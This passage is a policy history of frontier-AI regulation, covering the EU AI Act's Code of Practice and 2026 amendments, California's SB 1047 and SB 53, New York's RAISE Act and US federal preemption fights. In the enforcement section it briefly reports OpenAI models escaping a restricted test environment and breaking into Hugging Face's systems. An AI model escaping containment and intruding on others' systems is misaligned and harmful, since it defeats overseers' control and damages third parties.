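The Act states those duties in a few paragraphs, so the AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of a voluntary code explaining what they require in practice. The experts included Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Nearly a thousand people from companies, universities and civil society took part, and the experts published three drafts before the final Code of Practice appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

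The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers who sign it promise to write a safety framework and to assess four dangers before release: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. A company can comply with the Act without signing, but it then has to convince the Commission of its compliance in some other way.

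In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused the Commission of giving the industry privileged access. They reported that model developers had their own workshops with the experts, while most civil-society participants joined large online meetings where they could do little except submit questions and vote for other people's. The difference in treatment had a legal basis. The Spanish draft of November 2023 already allowed the Commission to invite developers to help write the codes, and the final Act gives civil society a supporting role. Drafters also need to know from developers which tests are feasible, though neither reason shows that the result was balanced.

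The changes between drafts of the Code are more informative than the meeting lists. The first draft included large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that developers must assess, and the third moved it to a list of risks they might consider. Benifei and other legislators who had negotiated the Act protested. Defenders of the change could argue that the Act limits systemic risk to dangers specific to the most capable models, and small models can discriminate too. Every draft required developers to assess the dangers that safety advocates cared about most, so if companies did weaken the Code, the ethics critics lost more than the safety advocates.

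The American government also opposed the draft Code. Its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments in April 2025, two months after Vice President Vance criticized European regulation in Paris. The Commission published the Code despite the objections.

By 1 August 2025, 26 companies had signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code went far beyond the Act. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, accepting the rules on catastrophic risk but rejecting those on copyright. xAI's choice is roughly the opposite of what one would expect if developers found safety rules the hardest to accept.

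### "Stop the clock"

A week before the Code came out, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. They wanted to postpone both the high-risk rules, due in August 2026, and the duties for general-purpose models, due within weeks. The campaign came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, set up by General Catalyst, an investment firm that had invested in Mistral. Zu Fürstenberg, an organizer of the 2023 letter, had joined General Catalyst when it merged with La Famiglia.

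The trade association CCIA had made a similar request in June. The Commission's spokesman replied on 4 July that there would be no pause, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who had written the EU's main report on competitiveness, called for pausing the high-risk rules until governments understood their drawbacks better.

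On 19 November 2025 the Commission changed its mind about those rules and proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to amend the Act. It first wanted the high-risk duties to start only after it had confirmed that companies had the means to comply, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. More than 120 civil-society organizations and trade unions had opposed the Commission's wider plan to loosen EU digital laws, including those on privacy.

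### The 2026 amendments

Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026. On 16 June, Parliament adopted a position that matched the final law (European Parliament, 2026), and the Council gave final approval on 29 June (Garrigues, *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*). The amending law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original high-risk rules would have applied. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes this sequence.

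The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and credit, a delay of 16 months. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The legislators also took machinery out of the full set of high-risk rules, relaxed some paperwork for smaller companies, and softened the duty to train staff in using AI.

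The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changes only one paragraph of the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, the one on codes of practice. The Commission can no longer give such a code general legal force across the EU. It must still publish an assessment of whether a code is adequate, and developers can still rely on one that passes. The duties on general-purpose models, including testing, are unchanged, as are the 10^25 threshold, the open-source exemption and the start date.

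Other amendments made the law stricter. Legislators banned AI systems that make images of child abuse or sexual images of real people without their consent. They also gave the AI Office sole charge of most AI products built by the same company or group as the general-purpose model they run on, with powers to inspect premises and impose fines (Inside Privacy, 2026).

Legislators said they delayed the rules because the technical standards were not ready. These standards turn vague duties, such as making a system "accurate", into tests a manufacturer can run. European standards bodies had fallen behind, and many governments were late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules. If the rules had taken effect on time, companies would have been legally bound by them without an agreed way to comply.

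Campaigners describe the same events as a victory for lobbyists. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025, before the proposal came out, that technology companies and the American government were pressing for a softer Act. Both accounts can be true, since late standards gave the Commission a respectable reason to grant something companies already wanted. But a concession to lobbyists should have started with the duties on general-purpose models, which Meta, Google and Washington complained about most. Legislators left those duties in place, and the argument about standards did not apply to them because the Code of Practice already explained how to meet them. This fits the official explanation of late standards better, although the high-risk rules may not have needed so long a delay.

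### Enforcement begins

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

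By the autumn, the loudest complaints were that the Act did too little. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, published by the Future of Life Institute, cites a *New York Times* report that the AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people. Voss said that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

The December 2023 compromise also left a gap that few people discussed at the time. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), negotiators announced that the Act would cover finished systems and models but not those still in development. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The *New York Times* found that it was unclear whether the Commission could act, because the law generally exempts testing before release.

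## California's SB 1047, 2024

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, while European governments were still approving the final text of the AI Act. The bill proposed binding safety duties for frontier model developers, most of which have their headquarters in California. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Wiener and the legislature's committees rewrote the bill several times before it passed, so some claims about it were true only of certain versions.

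### What the final bill required

The version that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

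Wiener aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model committing serious crimes with little human supervision. Other harms of comparable severity also counted, but harm from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

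- Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. It also had to write a safety plan, including how it would test for critical harm, and publish the plan with redactions.
- Before releasing the model or using it commercially, the developer had to test whether it could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, keep records good enough for somebody else to repeat the tests, and add safeguards. It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk.
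- From 2026 the developer had to hire an independent auditor every year. It also had to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance each year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Most of these duties required "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. A developer had to be as careful as a sensible company would be in its position, but did not have to guarantee that nothing would go wrong. To judge this, a court would consider how good the safety plan was, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with the plans of companies with similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

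The attorney general could sue a developer that broke the rules. The fine was up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent for later ones. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum fines were $10 million and then $30 million. The fines applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also seek damages, or a court order to make the developer stop.

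The bill protected employees and contractors who told the attorney general or the state's labour commissioner that a developer was breaking the rules. It also protected those who warned about a dangerous model below the thresholds, even if the employer had broken no law. It required developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for complaints and give each person who complained a monthly update on the developer's response.

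### How the bill changed

Trade associations for the largest technology companies opposed the bill from February, but start-ups, investors and accelerationists joined them only in the spring, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. By then the bill was moving easily through the Senate, which passed it by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. Wiener held a public meeting about the bill on 30 May and promised to change it.

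Critics had good reason to dislike the early text. The California Legislature's April draft covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the cost, and any model expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much computing. Developers get more out of the same amount of computing every year, so the second test would have covered models trained with less and less of it.

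The April draft also let a developer avoid most of the bill's duties by certifying, before training, that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) called this a catch-22, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and concluded that the bill would stop companies from training frontier models. The Senate Judiciary Committee answered in its analysis that a developer who could not certify this could still train the model if it put the safeguards in place first. CalChamber was wrong that the bill would stop training, but right that the certificate made little sense. An Assembly committee removed the certification provision in June.

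Wiener's largest set of amendments came on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explained them for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The main changes over the year were:

| | April draft | June draft | Final bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or performance like that of such a model in 2024 | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | As in June |
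| Fine-tuned models | The original developer stays responsible | A new covered model from 3 × 10^25 operations | A new covered model from 3 × 10^25 operations, if over $10 million |
| Safety standard | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Shutdown | The model and all its copies in a person's "custody, control, or possession" | Any covered model, and modified versions the developer controls | Only what the developer controls |
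| Annual statement | Sworn under penalty of perjury | Sworn under penalty of perjury | Signed, with no new criminal penalty |
| Fines | For any violation | For any violation | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| New regulator | Frontier Model Division | The same, under a five-member board | A nine-member board, with no division |

Some of these changes came from Anthropic. In *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, Zeff (2024) quotes Wiener as having accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" from the company. A few amendments made the bill stricter by requiring developers to publish their safety plans, rather than send them only to the regulator, and by starting audits in 2026 instead of 2028.

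The amendments did not win over the trade associations. In CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to legislators on 23 August, a coalition of business groups wrote that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill. They acknowledged that the perjury penalty had been removed, but still objected to liability for what others did with a model, to the records that cloud companies would have to keep on customers, and to a state law instead of a national one. Better drafting could not have satisfied anyone who opposed all regulation of models, or any regulation of them by a state.

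The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended version 30–9 the next day, according to the Wikipedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The final bill was milder than the version the Senate had approved in May, but eight more senators voted against it.

### A start-up that fine-tunes an open model

Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model that is large enough for the bill to cover, and adapts it to hospital paperwork. It rents 1,000 H100 chips for ten days at $3 an hour each. If the chips run at 40 per cent of their peak speed, the fine-tuning takes

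1,000 × 864,000 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10^23 operations

and costs 1,000 × 240 hours × $3 = $720,000.

Under the April draft, a start-up that modified another company's model had no safety duties of its own. The company that published the original model was also responsible for modified versions, and would have had to impose "reasonable requirements" on the start-up.

Under the June draft the start-up was also exempt, since it had used only about 1 per cent of the 3 × 10^25 operations that would have made it a developer. But the new regulator could have lowered that threshold from 2027, and the draft had no minimum cost for fine-tuning. Under the final bill the start-up was exempt because $720,000 is far below the $10 million minimum, which only the legislature could change.

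At the same prices, 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $62 million. The $10 million minimum therefore did not affect companies fine-tuning models in 2024, but it protected them in case prices fell or the regulator later became stricter.

A start-up that trained its own model had more to fear from the early text. The April draft could have covered a model trained in 2026 for $20 million if it matched the best models of 2024, but the June draft and the final bill would not have.

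The final bill was less clear about who was responsible for the start-up's modified copy. It counted a fine-tuned model as a "derivative" only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this left out the cheap copies that most people make, which was probably a drafting mistake. A court could still have considered whether the original developer's carelessness had materially enabled the harm.

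### The opponents

Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator led the public campaign against the bill. Y Combinator's head of public policy, Luther Lowe, said its letter had "bubbled up from our community of founders in less than 48 hours", according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). More than 140 start-ups signed the letter. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta founded six months earlier, also published a statement opposing the bill, as the accelerationist newsletter From the New World reported with approval. Wiener compared the dispute to the gang war in *West Side Story* and told Fortune (2024), "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is".

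Meta and Google objected in letters to Wiener. Chamber of Progress, which both companies had supported, argued that an early draft favoured the largest existing models and anything built on them over new competitors. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI wrote jointly about the bill's effect on open models. Andrew Ng argued that legislators should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

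Opposition grew in early August, when critics published op-eds, white papers and open letters within about a week. Pirate Wires (2024) called them leaders from Silicon Valley, academia and Washington. The most influential was probably Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist often called the godmother of AI, who wrote in *Fortune* that the bill would harm universities, small companies and open-source developers. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up, World Labs.

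On 15 August, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, and seven other Californian Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. The next day Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". A week later OpenAI, which had asked Congress to introduce licensing the year before, came out against the bill and said that Congress should set the rules. In *Lies and deception*, an attack on the campaign against the bill, the journalist Garrison Lovely points out that Pelosi cited Li and that OpenAI then cited Pelosi. CalChamber also quoted Pelosi to state legislators. Li's op-ed thus gave other opponents something to cite, but this doesn't show that any of them would have supported the bill without it.

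The Democrats in Congress also complained that developers would have to follow federal testing guidance that did not exist yet. In *Setting the Record Straight*, the bill's supporters replied that federal officials had published guidance in July and that the bill did not require anyone to follow it. The reply was correct about the August version of the bill, which only required developers to "consider" such guidance. The April version would have required developers without an exemption to implement it.

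After the vote, opponents turned to Newsom. The National Venture Capital Association sent him its *Request for Veto* (2024) on 12 September, and 228 people signed an *Open Letter* calling for a veto. Three Berkeley computer scientists headed the list, which also included Yann LeCun, Guillaume Verdon, Aaron Gokaslan, two partners at Andreessen Horowitz, and staff of the Abundance Institute, Chamber of Progress and the Center for Data Innovation. Few other documents from the period list open-source developers, accelerationists, and staff of free-market institutes and trade associations together. The big civil-liberties organizations did not sign, and neither did the ethics scholars who had responded to the pause letter.

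### The supporters, and Anthropic in between

The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth group now called Encode. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig backed the bill in a public letter that called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, some of which opposed the bill, asked Newsom to sign it. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 120 people from Hollywood, including the actors Mark Ruffalo and Jane Fonda, also asked him to sign.

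Elon Musk was the only head of a major AI company to endorse the bill outright. On 26 August he wrote that, all things considered, California should "probably pass" it. His company xAI would have had to comply. The bill would also have burdened OpenAI, which Musk was suing, but he had called for AI regulation for about a decade.

Anthropic changed its position after the bill was amended. In July it offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it, objecting mainly to the new regulator and to the state's power to penalize a developer before any harm had occurred. Wiener's amendments partly met both objections. On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this and still had concerns about parts of it. Anthropic never went further than that. Opponents could not say that every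 developer rejected the bill, although only Musk's company firmly endorsed it.

### Jail for developers

Y Combinator's warning about jail was false for every version of the bill. Drafts before August did attach a perjury penalty to the annual statement, but it applied to officers who lied, not to those who honestly misjudged a risk.

In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, a question-and-answer piece from Andreessen Horowitz, Anjney Midha (2024) spoke of founders risking "jail time or financial ruin". The introduction said only that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the regulator could lead to a perjury charge. Midha also claimed that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" to cause the harms listed in the bill, but no draft required this. The firm's chief legal officer later quoted the July text, which stated that "reasonable assurance" did not mean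 certainty.

That officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, made the best version of the perjury argument in a letter to Wiener on 2 August (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). He argued that company officers would have to swear to estimates, such as how large a harm a model might "reasonably" cause, and that their lawyers would advise them to list every conceivable danger, which would tell the regulator little. This was a fair criticism of the paperwork, but it did not show that officers were likely to go to prison. Wiener dropped the perjury penalty two weeks later, though lying to the state in a compliance statement could still have been an offence under existing law.

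### The end of open source

The April draft justified much of the alarm about its effect on open models. Before release, a developer had to have safeguards that would "prevent an individual" from using a modified version of the model to cause a critical harm, which nobody can do once strangers have downloaded the weights. It was also unclear whether the duty to shut down "all copies" covered copies on other people's computers.

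In June the Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection tried to settle the shutdown question, and assured open-source developers that models they downloaded would contain no kill switch. Ramaswamy noticed that the committee's wording did not quite guarantee this. The draft applied the shutdown duty to modified versions only if they were "controlled by a developer", but did not include that limit for the original model. Wiener added it, and after that it was false to claim that a developer would need a way to switch off published copies.

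The committee's staff noted that, according to OpenAI, a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens, while GPT-4 had reportedly been trained on 13 trillion tokens. Yet under the bill, the original developer stayed responsible for modified versions until someone had fine-tuned the model with 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the training threshold. The staff doubted that any developer could guarantee the safety of every modified version below that limit.

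The reasonable care standard made the duty easier to meet but did not remove it. A developer planning to publish a model would still have had to consider what the model could do after someone removed its refusals. If it could help make a biological weapon, the bill would have blocked publication. Supporters wanted this result, and it would have limited how Meta released its most capable models.

The signatories who wrote that the bill would "kill" open source were still wrong about the models people were using. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight model in 2024, was well under the threshold, so researchers and start-ups could have kept downloading and adapting it. No one can know whether Meta would have published its next model, or a later one, under the bill.

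CalChamber overstated developers' liability when it wrote in a floor alert that they would be "automatically liable" for whatever others built. A developer was liable only if it had broken one of its duties, and the August text excluded harm that its model had not materially enabled. CalChamber also listed automated phishing as an example of a "critical harm", but phishing would have qualified only if it caused a disaster on the scale of the other critical harms.

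### Harm to small firms

In its letter, Andreessen Horowitz called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" because even young AI companies often raised more than that. Some did, but a company that spends $100 million on computing for a single model is not small. Ramaswamy also warned that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, but the bill's definition of a developer included only those who did the original training or a very large amount of fine-tuning.

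He misread the fine-tuning rule when he estimated its reach. He counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations and expected the number to at least triple within a year. But the rule applied only to additional training on a model that the bill already covered, and companies had trained all three from scratch.

Midha asked whether the $100 million included salaries and data. The bill already excluded both by counting only the market price of the computing, but it did not settle whether earlier, failed training runs counted.

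The more serious risk was indirect. Larger companies such as Meta might stop publishing the open models that start-ups build on. Many founders who signed the *Open Letter* gave this reason. Jeffrey Quesnelle, whose company Nous Research adapts open models, wrote that the company had begun moving its offices out of California. The letter is good evidence that founders feared the bill, but weak evidence of what Meta would have done.

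Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute argued that if courts judge reasonable care partly by what similar companies do, the safest course for each company is to copy the others, and new safety methods become a legal risk. Comparison with other developers was indeed one of the four factors a court would consider under the bill, but none of them was conclusive. The same argument could be made about negligence law in medicine, where doctors do adopt new treatments, though often slowly.

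The constitutional question was also unsettled. Ramaswamy claimed that the bill would burden interstate commerce far more than it would benefit California, and that it could apply even to developers that did no business there. In 2023 the Supreme Court had upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, although nearly all the pork came from other states. But most of the justices accepted that a heavy enough burden could invalidate a state law, and the pork ban at least applied to sales within the state.

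### What the polls measured

Supporters and opponents of the bill each published polls that favoured their position. David Binder Research, working for the Center for AI Safety, reported in June that 77 per cent of likely voters supported the bill. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found 59 per cent of Californians in favour and 20 per cent against in July, and 65 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against in early August. CalChamber's poll found 28 per cent in favour and 46 per cent against.

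The wording of CalChamber's question largely explains the difference. CalChamber told respondents that the law would create a new state agency, that small start-ups might be fined tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California and take jobs with them. It did not mention catastrophic harm. The claim about start-ups was misleading, given the $100 million minimum.

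Critics had complained that the AI Policy Institute's earlier questions favoured the bill. For its last poll, in late August, the institute wrote the question with Dean Ball, a prominent opponent then at Mercatus, and gave respondents arguments from both sides. Seventy per cent supported the bill and 13 per cent opposed it, so slanted wording alone does not seem to explain the earlier results.

Most respondents had probably never heard of the bill before the pollster described it. The polls are therefore good evidence that Californians liked the idea of mandatory safety testing, but poor evidence of what they thought about liability for open models or the choice between state and federal law.

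### The veto

Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons for the veto in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". It applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting. Finally, Newsom wanted a law based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and rejected the view that California had no role.

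Newsom's first reason has some merit, because a cheap model might one day be dangerous, and the regulator could lower the computing threshold but not the $100 million minimum. But the April draft included a test that would have covered efficient smaller models. Wiener dropped that test and added the minimum cost after industry complained that the definition was vague and too broad, so the bill's opponents had helped create the gap that Newsom criticized.

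Newsom's second reason suits laws on hiring or credit better than a law on catastrophic risk. A model that can explain how to make a biological weapon is dangerous wherever people use it, including in a general chatbot. The third reason is harder to dismiss, since in 2024 there was little public evidence that any model came close to causing a critical harm. Wiener replied that he was creating a duty to find out whether models could cause such harm. He also complained that Newsom had criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough (TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*).

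The veto message resembles the opponents' letters in places. CalChamber had argued since April that judging risk by a model's size was both "overly broad and too narrow", which is close to Newsom's first two points. Newsom did not mention perjury, start-ups or kill switches, the subjects of the loudest public campaign. He also did not mention open source, though two weeks earlier he had told a Salesforce conference that he worried about a "chilling effect" on open source. The resemblance may reflect lobbying, but academics with no connection to CalChamber made the same arguments.

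Opponents of the bill certainly had access to Newsom. Politico reported that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and old friend of the governor, to work on it. Supporters also had access, through unions and Hollywood donors whom a Democratic governor would be reluctant to offend. The veto could also be explained without lobbying. California relies heavily on income tax from technology workers and investors, and Newsom opened his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state. Pelosi and Lofgren's opposition had made it easy for a Democrat to reject the bill. Newsom also vetoed roughly one in six of the bills he received that year.

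Newsom's later actions are better evidence of which objections mattered to him. On the day of the veto he announced that leading researchers, including Li, would help the state develop new rules (Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024)). A year later he signed SB 53, which also singles out the largest models but has no shutdown duty, outside audits or liability for critical harm, so his complaint about size cannot have been decisive on its own. Either the weight of the duties mattered more to him than he wrote, or his experts convinced him that a crude threshold is acceptable when the duties are light.

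The legislature did not try to override the veto, which would have required two-thirds of each house. The Senate had passed the bill with three votes more than that, but the Assembly had fallen six short, and California's legislators had not overridden a governor since 1979. Martin Casado, an Andreessen Horowitz partner and one of the bill's most forceful critics, said in December that he was tired of venture capitalists leading the debate on regulation (Brice (2024), in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*). His firm was lobbying against New York's RAISE Act within months.

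## State laws and the campaign for federal preemption, 2025 and 2026

The industry took eight months to defeat SB 1047, and the outcome depended on one governor's veto. In 2025 state legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills, and companies could not expect to win that fight in every state every year. That May, Republicans in Congress tried an easier method, a federal ban on enforcing state AI laws. The ban failed, and California and New York enacted the first American laws on frontier models. Members of Congress who wanted to override those laws then began to offer federal safety requirements in exchange.

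### What California and New York signed

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Scott Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in January 2025. It protected whistleblowers at AI companies and revived CalCompute, a public computing cluster, both among the least disputed parts of SB 1047. In June, experts Newsom had commissioned recommended more transparency from developers. In July, Wiener added requirements for published safety plans and incident reports. He also proposed yearly outside audits from 2030 but dropped them before the final vote. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

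New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after its sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, agreed to rewrite it. Hochul wanted to replace most of the text with language from California's SB 53. The sponsors accepted California's framework but kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and gained a new office in New York's financial regulator to oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027.

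| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed | RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act, as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full duties apply to | Developers of models that cost over $100 million in computing | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing | Developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
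| Reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fines | 10 per cent of computing cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The second row matters most. Under SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, a state could have gone to court because a model was too dangerous to release. The signed laws require a developer to write, publish and follow a plan, but neither sets a minimum standard for it, so a company that publishes and follows a weak plan has probably obeyed the law.

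The milder SB 53 won over some companies that had opposed SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. In August, OpenAI had asked him to treat companies as compliant if they had already signed the EU's Code of Practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. The law does not do this, though it lets California accept federal incident reports in place of its own once a suitable federal rule exists. Meta called the law a positive step. Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, credited Wiener with restraint.

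Andreessen Horowitz conceded that SB 53 made allowances for start-ups, but still objected to a state regulating how companies develop AI. The trade associations opposed the bill to the end. In New York, OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the rewritten RAISE Act and asked Congress to pass a national law.

Lobbying may have weakened the New York law, since investors had campaigned against it for months and Hochul removed the provision they had most reason to fear. But she could also have wanted to match California regardless of the lobbying, because a second state with the same definitions and thresholds made it harder to complain about a patchwork of state laws.

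SB 53 also contains a small preemption clause, which stops Californian cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Wiener and his allies evidently saw the case for a single set of rules within California, so they disagreed with Congress about who should write the rules and how strict they should be.

### The ten-year moratorium

Free-market institutes came up with the idea of a general pause on state AI laws. In 2024 Adam Thierer of R Street proposed a "learning period" moratorium, under which Congress would stop states from regulating AI while people learned what the technology did. Supporters compared it to a 1998 law that barred states from taxing internet access.

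In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a preemption provision to the budget bill that carried most of President Trump's domestic programme. It would have barred states from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions for ten years. It exempted laws that made AI easier to use and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. It included no federal rules to replace the state ones.

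The sponsors put the moratorium in the budget bill because a budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats, so an ordinary bill would have needed at least seven Democrats. But every part of a budget bill must mainly concern federal spending or taxes, and a ban on state laws does not. The House passed the bill on 22 May, 215 to 214. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene then wrote that she had not known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no.

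To satisfy the budget rule, Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, changed the ban so that states would have to stop enforcing their AI laws only if they wanted a share of a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Critics thought the wording also put at risk states' existing grants from a $42 billion broadband programme.

On 29 June Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. They cut the pause to five years and added the limited exemptions that EPIC objected to, for matters such as child safety and artists' voices. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to strike the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 in the early hours of 1 July, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep the moratorium.

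The vote count overstates the opposition to the moratorium. Even Cruz voted to remove his provision, because by then it had no chance and nobody gained by defending it. But if every Democrat voted no, the moratorium's supporters could lose only three Republicans, and Blackburn, Josh Hawley and several others had already objected.

### The alliance that beat the moratorium

Frontier AI had little to do with the result, because most of the moratorium's opponents were protecting laws on other subjects. In July 2025 no state had a law on frontier models in force, and Illinois's bill was a year away.

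- Attorneys general enforce state consumer law, and 40 of them, from both parties, wrote to Congress in May. More than 260 state legislators, from every state, followed in June.
- Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to remove the provision. They supported the rest of Trump's bill, so their letter gave Republican senators a way to oppose the moratorium without opposing the president.
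- Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media had spent years getting states to act on social media and had started on chatbots. Parents whose children had come to harm online spoke for them.
- Unions, including the AFL-CIO and the Teamsters, wanted states to remain free to regulate automation and the monitoring of workers. The actors' union and the music business wanted to keep laws such as Tennessee's, which protects singers from imitations of their voices.
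- AI safety groups, among them Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), wanted to protect bills such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called a ten-year moratorium far too blunt in the *New York Times*.

Populists on the right, including Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, also campaigned against the moratorium, calling it a gift to technology companies. The civil-liberties groups described earlier opposed it too.

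These groups only had to agree that states should be able to regulate AI, and could disagree about how. An alliance like that is much easier to hold together than one that has to draft a law. The safety groups gained the most from it, because frontier models had no constituency as large as parents or musicians, and few senators would have risked much to save a bill about them.

The record is clearest about Blackburn. She represented Nashville's musicians, had spent years on a child-safety bill, and reversed herself within about a day after child-safety groups and Bannon's allies attacked the compromise. She said Congress should not block the states until it had passed protections of its own, which left room for a deal that paired preemption with federal protections.

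### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that Republicans were "again shopping language" for it. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, hoped to attach preemption to the defence bill, which attracts provisions that could not pass alone because Congress passes it every year. Trump called on social media for a single federal standard. Thirty-six attorneys general and some Republican governors objected, and in early December Scalise conceded that the defence bill was not the right place for preemption.

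The main obstacle was still that the defence bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and its Republican sponsors were offering little that Democrats wanted. Both sides broadly agreed on national security, but that gave them no reason to settle a separate dispute about state power.

On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, because under the Constitution state law gives way only to federal law, which means a statute or a rule that a statute authorizes. The order therefore worked indirectly:

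1. The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states, for example on the ground that their laws burden interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal law.
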